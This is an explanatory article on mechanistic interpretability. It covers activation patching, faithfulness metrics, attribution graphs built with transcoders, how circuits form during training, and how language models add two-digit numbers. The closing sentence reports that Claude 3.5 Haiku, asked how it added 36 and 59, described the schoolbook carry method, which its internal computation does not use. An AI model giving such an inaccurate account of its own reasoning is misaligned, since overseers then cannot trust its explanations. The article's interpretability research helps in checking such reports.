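# Tracking how circuits form during training, with addition as the main case

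## Features, circuits, checkpoints and phase changes

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they work together to produce its behaviour. It is needed because people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns, a gap that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in the introduction to their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

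Much of this research looks for circuits, which are groups of connected parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single saved copy of it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Position*. They want researchers to treat a model as a snapshot of a process, and to ask why it developed a behaviour as well as how it carries it out. Explaining why a behaviour developed means following its circuit through training.

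### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and sometimes whole numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

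Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In the prompt "36 + 59 =", the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign, while the two numbers sit at earlier positions, and only attention heads can carry them across. MLP neurons (short for multilayer perceptron) work at each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Everything that heads and neurons do therefore ends in an addition:

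stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP neurons

This makes it possible to ask how much any one term contributed.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often work with the difference between two logits, such as those for "95" and "94". This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means the model gives "95" about twenty times the probability of "94".

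### Features and circuits

A part's activation is the value it takes on a given input. A feature is a direction or a unit in the activations that stands for something a person can describe, for example "this number ends in 6". A neuron often doesn't correspond to exactly one feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of thing. The usual explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons. Since most features are absent from any one input, several can share a neuron and seldom interfere.

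Many researchers train a second, sparse model whose units, called learned features, are easier to interpret. One example is a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer. It is unclear how much this helps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 ordinary neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. With a good method for ranking the neurons, these circuits were about as small as circuits built from learned features. They also note that applying learned features throughout a training run takes extra computation, which matters more for studying how circuits form than for studying a finished model. Neurons are already part of every checkpoint, so using them avoids this extra computation.

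*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the graph of a model's computations. Nodes may be coarse (an attention head, a whole MLP layer) or fine (a neuron, a feature), and edges connect each node to the nodes it feeds. An attribution graph applies the same idea to a single prompt.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

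Researchers can test whether a head matters for addition by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, and checking whether the model gets sums wrong. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

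Ablating a head removes everything it carries, which may include both the second number and the fact that the text is arithmetic. Activation patching instead replaces the head's activation with its value on another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "36 + 51 =" (answer 87) and save its activations, then run it on "36 + 59 =" (answer 95) while overwriting one head's output with the saved one. If the logit of "87" rises and that of "95" falls, the head carried some information about the difference between 59 and 51. The researcher then repeats the test on every other head. Patching only detects information that differs between the two prompts, so a head that deals only with the 36 will not show up.

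It also matters which run receives the activation copied from the other. Putting wrong values into a good run tests whether a part is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers put right values into a bad run. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that neither matters, but restoring one in a bad run brings the right answer back. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other parts compensated for about 70 percent of what an ablation had removed.

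Faithfulness judges a whole proposed circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit c and measures how much of the performance is left:

F(c) = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

If the score is a logit difference, and it is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone, then F(c) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

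A circuit's faithfulness score can fall below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits that handle ambiguous sentences. The first circuit recovers only a fifth of the full model's effect, so most of the mechanism is missing. The second produces more than three times the full model's effect, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that reduce the effect. The score also depends on the ablation method, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) demonstrated on a well-known circuit, so a comparison between two moments of training needs the same ablation at both. Early in training, the score can be almost meaningless because it is divided by the difference between the full model's performance and the ablated model's, which may be very small.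 If the full model scores 0.6 and the ablated one 0.5, a circuit that scores 0.7 gets a faithfulness of 2.

High faithfulness shows what a circuit can do alone. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit, because other parts may compensate when the circuit is removed. Arora and colleagues check for this dependence by ablating the circuit and computing the same ratio for the rest of the model. They call this ratio completeness, and it is 0 for a perfect circuit.

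### Steps, tokens, loss and checkpoints

At each training step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true tokens more probable. The loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true next token), so lower is better. A loss of 3.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.4 percent for the true token, and a loss of 2.68 to about 6.9 percent.

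Training steps are a poor unit for comparing models because batch sizes differ. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that OLMo 1B had trained on 10 billion tokens by step 5,000, and OLMoE 1B-7B on 41 billion by step 10,000. Each OLMoE step therefore covers about twice as much text, so the number of training tokens is a safer measure.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. The Pythia models, a family of open language models made for this kind of research, each have 154 checkpoints: one from before training starts, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Comparing two consecutive checkpoints shows only the net change in the weights between them.

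### Four meanings of "phase change"

Researchers often report that a circuit appeared in a phase change, or phase transition. The term comes from physics, where it means a change that becomes truly sharp in a suitable limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that the term is useful in machine learning only when the person using it names a measurable statistic. Researchers use at least four such statistics.

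A sudden drop in loss is the most visible. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and saw the loss fall steeply over some 20,000 to 30,000 steps. They also tracked how strongly attention heads focused on grammatically related words. This internal measure jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Later, while the loss was still falling, came a jump in a task score, the model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. What looks like one event in the loss was two events inside the model and its behaviour. (Grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples, is also a jump in a task score.)

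The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Around the current setting, the ground may rise in every direction, or it may be flat in many, so that the weights can shift without changing the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this shape through the training of a model with about 3 million parameters, using an estimate called the local learning coefficient. They divided the run into five stages and identified changes in the model's structure or behaviour that coincided with four of them, but found no significant change in the fifth.

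An invented run shows how far apart these events can lie. The model trains on ordinary text that contains a few sums.

| Step | Loss on all text | Complexity estimate from the loss geometry | Strength of a "last digit" feature (0 to 1) | Sums answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.60 | 20 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 4.50 | 21 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 3.70 | 23 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 3.62 | 38 | 0.12 | 1% |
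| 5,000 | 3.55 | 39 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 6,000 | 3.49 | 40 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 7,000 | 3.44 | 40 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 8,000 | 3.40 | 41 | 0.79 | 78% |

The loss drops by step 3,000, perhaps because the model has learned to copy repeated phrases, which is unrelated to addition. The geometry shifts by step 4,000 and the feature appears by step 5,000. Accuracy doesn't rise until step 7,000, because an answer with the correct last digit is still wrong if the tens digit is wrong. The improvement in addition isn't visible in the loss curve. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.0005.

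Averaging does hide events of this kind in real loss curves. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token plateaued, fell within a short stretch of training, then plateaued again at a lower level. These falls came at different times for different tokens, and their sum was a smooth curve.

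### What the finished model does not show

A mechanism can shape a model's behaviour for a while and then lose its influence. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in only 32 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The same dip in accuracy appeared in all nine other runs they examined.

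They then patched the residual stream at the second "John". At step 2,000, this raised the average logit difference in favour of the right name from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the same patch lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. Information at that position therefore hurt the answer early in training but supported it by the end. Part of the early harm came from heads that copied the repeated name forward, while a head that suppresses that name became effective only later. An analysis of the final checkpoint alone would find the suppression but could easily miss the earlier period when copying was stronger.

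Checkpoints also show the order of events. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, heads that attend to the previous token formed before induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. The heads had begun to connect with each other even earlier, before any measurable change in the model's output. Sometimes the training history changes how much a finding about the finished model matters. Neurons that respond to only one class of output once looked like a promising route to interpretability. Biderman and colleagues recount that later work showed these neurons harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training.

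The order in which mechanisms appear does not prove that a later one needed an earlier one. Testing that requires intervening in training. Chen and colleagues added a penalty that kept attention heads from focusing on grammatically related words, and the model failed to develop a command of complex grammar. Ablating those heads in a finished model could show only whether the model uses them now. Yet applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than applying no penalty, though the advantage disappeared with much longer training, so the early structure had been competing with something useful. Researchers can also vary the training data. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

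### Why addition is a good test case

For most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed circuit may look plausible without being real. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives this as its reason for choosing arithmetic, and examines 46 small transformers, many of them more than 99.999 percent accurate. The inputs are also easy to list in full, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100. Mueller and colleagues built their arithmetic task from all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers, which gave about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions in several wordings.

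Addition also consists of smaller skills that a model may learn at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how their losses changed. The groups matched the digit positions of the answer. When they also split each change in loss by the direction the weights had moved, they could identify carrying as a separate skill.

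Tokenization limits the choice of language model. Llama 3.1 represents most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore ran its arithmetic experiments only on Llama. If an answer spanned several tokens, the circuit for adding would be mixed with whatever the model does to write a number out piece by piece. The model must also be able to add. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96 percent of the additions correctly and GPT-2 Small answered none correctly.

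A network's correct answers don't show how it computed them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It represented the numbers as waves and added them using trigonometry, but researchers recognised this strategy only after analysing the trained network's internals.

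## How to build an attribution graph for one prompt

To follow a circuit through training, a researcher first needs a description of it in one model. Patching can locate the heads and layers that matter, but someone still has to work out what each does. An attribution graph breaks the computation into smaller pieces that a person can label. It covers one prompt and one output token, such as the "95" after "36 + 59 =". Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt and the most likely answers. The number on each edge is how much one node raised or lowered another.

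*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders and treats the remaining nonlinear steps as fixed, so one feature's effect on another is a simple product.

### Training the transcoders

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. In between, it has far more features than the layer has neurons, and training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

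feature activations at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x is the residual stream, E is the encoder matrix that features read with, and D stands for the decoder matrices that they write with. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term of the sum.

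Training minimises the total of two terms:

reconstruction error = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ × sum over all features i of tanh(c × ‖D_i‖ × a_i)

Here y is the real MLP output, and ‖D_i‖ is the length of the vector made by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors. Including ‖D_i‖ prevents the transcoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and huge decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, giving 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.995 for an input of 3. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

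Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

This training takes an estimated 210 hours on one H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one, and it would have to be repeated for every checkpoint.

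### Making the effects linear

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, those to which the original gave a probability above 80 percent. Errors accumulate because each layer reads a residual stream that earlier errors have distorted.

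Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token position. Adding these differences back as constants makes the copy match the original exactly on that prompt. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. Any transcoder would match after this correction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder found the right mechanism.

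Two nonlinear steps remain outside the features. Attention heads compute how much each position attends to every earlier one, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. The researcher copies the attention weights and the divisors from the original run and holds them fixed. If a head at the equals sign has an attention weight of 0.7 on "59", it then adds 0.7 times a fixed linear function of the stream at "59" to the stream at the equals sign. Doubling a feature's activation at "59" therefore doubles that feature's contribution through the head.

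This gives a simple formula for the edge from a source s to a target feature t:

edge(s→t) = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

To find the effective weight, the researcher traces what s writes along every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to where t reads, then takes the dot product of the result with t's encoder vector. Routes that pass through another feature don't count, because they appear in the graph as separate edges. One backward pass through the model, with all nonlinear steps held fixed, gives every edge into a target.

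### A small example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a feature at the equals sign of "36 + 59 =" responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Three sources feed it:

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6", at 36 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "ends in 9", at 59 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "plus sign", at + | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The edges add up to the target feature's input, 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4.0. If its threshold is 3.0, the target feature is active at 4.0. If the first number were 34, the "ends in 6" feature would be inactive and the input would be only 2.0, so the target feature would be inactive too. The threshold makes the target feature depend on both digits, even though the edges only add.

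A full graph can have millions of edges on a short prompt, so the researcher prunes it. The size of an edge isn't a good enough guide, because a large edge may lead to a feature that has no effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their total. In the example, the three sources supply 50, 45 and 5 percent of the input. If the target in turn supplies 40 percent of the input to the logit of "95", the influence of each source by this route is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Summing over all routes to the answer gives each node's total influence. With A as the matrix of these shares and I as the identity matrix, one calculation covers routes of every length:

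B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry roughly 80 percent of the influence on the answer, then the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. In the example, the researcher prunes the edge from the plus sign. The visible edges now add up to 3.8, but the feature's activation is still 4.0 because pruning changes only the diagram.

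### Error nodes and the replacement score

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A large one means the transcoder missed much of what an MLP layer wrote at its position. If it also has a strong influence on the answer, an important part of the explanation is missing. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious code. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

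The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logit of "95" gets 40 percent of its input from the last-digit feature, 30 percent from a feature for the rough size of the sum, and 30 percent from an error node. All of the last-digit feature's input traces back to the tokens through features, but half of the size feature's input comes from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55.

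A related measure, the completeness score, is calculated from individual steps rather than whole paths. It is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but very different replacement scores, 0.61 and 0.37. Longer paths are more likely to reach an error node. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, a two-step path would keep 0.8² = 64 percent of its influence, and a four-step path only 41 percent. A transcoder that shortens the paths can therefore have a higher replacement score even if the model itself doesn't take fewer steps.

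Researchers count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58.

### Grouping features and testing the graph

Even 55 nodes are hard to follow, and many of them do nearly the same thing. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one group, called a supernode. They group features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. The labels are also human judgements and can be wrong. From examples of ordinary text, they thought one feature represented sums ending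 in 5, but it responded to inputs ending in 6 and 9. They found the mistake when they looked at the feature's activity on every two-digit sum.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researcher has to test it on the original model by changing the activation of a group of features and measuring the effect on later features and the answer. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph contained one path from the word "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the features of the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

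Some results of this kind are uninformative. Suppose the graph has a chain in which A raises B, B raises C, and C raises the answer. Suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the researcher computed the edge from A to B using the same weights and keeps the attention patterns fixed during the test. The researcher learns more from checking whether C and the answer also fall.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Setting a feature to zero often changed little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its original value. For the group of features that promoted an acronym with A in the middle, even this had only a minor effect, but minus five times the original value had a clear one. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices make a positive result easier to get, so the experiments are better evidence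 that one group promotes another than of the exact size of an edge.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The effects became less similar with each additional layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

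### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are copied from the original run, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Sometimes that reason is the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues use the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which should continue with "Sally". An induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the match between the two "Aunts". Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph leads back to the letter of the right option but does not explain how the model recognised that option as right. Such graphs would therefore be little help in studying how induction heads form. The problem is smaller for addition, because the model still has to combine the digits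 after attention has brought them together.

The method could in principle extend to attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score comes from the dot product of a query at the attending position and a key at the position it attends to. Both are linear functions of the residual stream once the normalisation is fixed, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

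One way to reduce that number is to learn a separate, smaller set of features for attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), an independent LessWrong post, does this for GPT-2. One transcoder learns features for the queries and another for the keys, and they are trained to reproduce each head's attention pattern. Other transcoders replace the heads' values and the MLP layers. Only about 10 to 20 query or key features are active per token, which leaves 100 to 400 feature pairs for each pair of positions. The circuit then includes the computation of where each head attends, but it also relies on more learned parts that can themselves be unfaithful.

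### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. This is often an advantage, because models tend to repeat and amplify the same information over many layers, and showing each repetition doesn't help the reader. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from token to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

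Critics argue that the training objective also rewards a cross-layer transcoder for skipping steps that the model takes. Suppose the model computes B from A in layer 1, and then C from B in layer 5. Per-layer transcoders need a feature in each of these layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single layer-1 feature that detects A can write B into the output of layer 1 and C into the output of layer 5. The graph would then have an edge from A to whatever depends on C, and would not show that the model used B to compute C.

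The sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut than for two separate features. If each decoder vector has length 1 and c × a is 1 (again, invented numbers), two separate features have a total penalty of tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52, in units of λ. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined decoder length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(1.41) = 0.89. If both solutions reconstruct the MLP outputs equally well, training favours the shortcut.

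Researchers have produced this failure in a tiny network with four true-or-false inputs and weights set by hand. The first layer checked whether exactly one of the first two inputs was true and did the same for the last two. The second layer checked whether both conditions held. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, even though the real network needed its second-layer neuron to give the answer. The transcoder had in effect learned a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs.

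One reply is that such tables become impractical for models with many more possible inputs, such as language models. Another is that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and this network had only 16 inputs, all of which the transcoder saw in training. Evidence from real models is indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed most of the answer to features in the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across layers. That fits the criticism, but nobody knows the true circuits, and the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that don't exist.

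Ameisen and colleagues accept part of the criticism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this reinforcement, and they say the graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works that way. They hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer's output keep the problem small. In their perturbation tests, the two kinds of transcoder agreed with the original model about equally well in direction, so those tests don't show which kind is more faithful.

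This is a serious problem for studying development, because if a transcoder has absorbed an intermediate step, researchers cannot use its features to find out when that step formed. Comparing the graph with one built from per-layer transcoders, and ablating the suspected step in the original model, would reveal some of these cases.

### One prompt and the whole model

A graph for "36 + 59 =" describes only that sum. Another sum may use different features, even where a person would expect the same ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word did so only in some contexts.

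Researchers can also read the connections between features directly from the weights, without choosing a prompt, but this links unrelated features too, sometimes strongly. The direct connection between two features is the dot product of the vector one writes with and the vector the other reads with. Thousands or millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and some dot products between unrelated features are not zero. Researchers call these connections interference weights if they do nothing useful for the model's predictions or make them worse.

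Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear example in a one-layer transformer. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still gets the word right because its other paths outweigh this connection. The full set of connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs has about 331 million weights, although the model has only 2.9 million parameters. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, but left some 99 million to interpret.

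An attribution graph avoids most of this clutter because it includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it leaves out strong connections between features that never occur together. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives this as the main reason Anthropic's team began studying attribution graphs.

A middle course is possible for narrow tasks. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and could then interpret most of the direct connections between them. They acknowledge that some of the roughly periodic features they found may be artefacts of the wave-like way models store numbers.

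### The method in late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can also build these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that works with popular models whose weights are public, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that already has an established explanation, so the graph can be compared with it.

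Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also challenged the need for transcoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the ordinary MLP neurons of language models are sparse, can be described concisely and fire predictably. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for features packed together in neurons. If so, they could study networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder outperformed neurons on every measure they tried. But they noted that the remaining steps of their method work with neurons as the nodes, and they expected such graphs to give useful results. A graph of neurons avoids the risk that a transcoder misrepresents the model's computation, and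 it fits with Arora and colleagues' finding that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour.

Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, has meanwhile given lower priority to describing models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing number of incidents in which someone had to find out why a model misbehaved. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering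 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

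## What the finished addition circuit of a language model looks like

Researchers have given three different accounts of how trained language models add two-digit numbers. Anthropic's attribution graphs show parallel paths that include lookup tables and meet at the answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a model that represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by rotation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each follow a simple rule. The three groups largely agree about where in the model addition takes place but disagree about how it works, and this disagreement affects what a researcher should look for in an early checkpoint.

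### Where the addition takes place

Nikankin and colleagues patched every attention head and MLP layer of Meta's Llama3-8B, one at a time and at each token position. For "36 + 59 =", the replacement activation might come from "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They measured how much each patch changed the probabilities of the two answers:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(95) − P*(95)) / P*(95) ]

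P is the probability before the patch and P* the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of "38" from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of "95" from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

The first MLP layer matters at the positions of the numbers and the plus sign. Some of its neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, with one attending to the first number, another to the plus sign and another to the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer at the equals sign. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream could predict the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

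For addition, six heads and the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.97. The average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division was 0.96. The score uses the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, so it is not the share of problems the circuit solves. If the right answer were "95" and the circuit gave it a logit of 19 but gave "94" a logit of 20, this ratio would be 0.95 even though the circuit's answer would be wrong.

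Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar layout in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads had 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of its 28 MLP layers had 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28.

### How to read an operand plot

To learn what a neuron or feature does at the equals sign, researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record its activation on each. An operand plot shows these activations as colours on a grid, where the first number sets the row and the second sets the column. Nikankin and colleagues made such plots for neurons, with numbers up to 300, and Ameisen and colleagues adopted them for transcoder features.

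| Pattern on the grid | What the unit responds to | Example for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A single row or column | One exact number | The second number is 59 |
| A broad band of rows or columns | The rough size of one number | The second number is near 59 |
| Every tenth row or column | The last digit of one number | The second number ends in 9 |
| Points ten squares apart | The last digits of both numbers | 6 and 9 |
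| A broad diagonal band | The rough size of the sum | The sum is near 92 |
| Diagonal lines ten squares apart | The last digit of the sum | The sum ends in 5 |

Sums with the same answer, such as 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57, lie on a diagonal. The width of a band shows how precise the unit is. A unit for "first number ends in 6, second ends in 9" covers 100 of the 10,000 squares, while a unit for "sum ends in 5" covers 1,000. Ten pairs of last digits give a sum that ends in 5, so ten units of the first kind could together drive one of the second.

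### Parallel paths and lookup tables

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59, features at the equals sign represent the last digit, the exact value and the rough size of each number. On one path, a lookup feature responds to the last digits 6 and 9 together and activates features for "sum ends in 5". Other paths combine the sizes with low or moderate precision, and one of them leads to a feature for "sum near 92". The paths meet in the last layers. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough estimate narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 would fit.

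Nothing in this graph corresponds to carrying the one. But when Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, including the carry.

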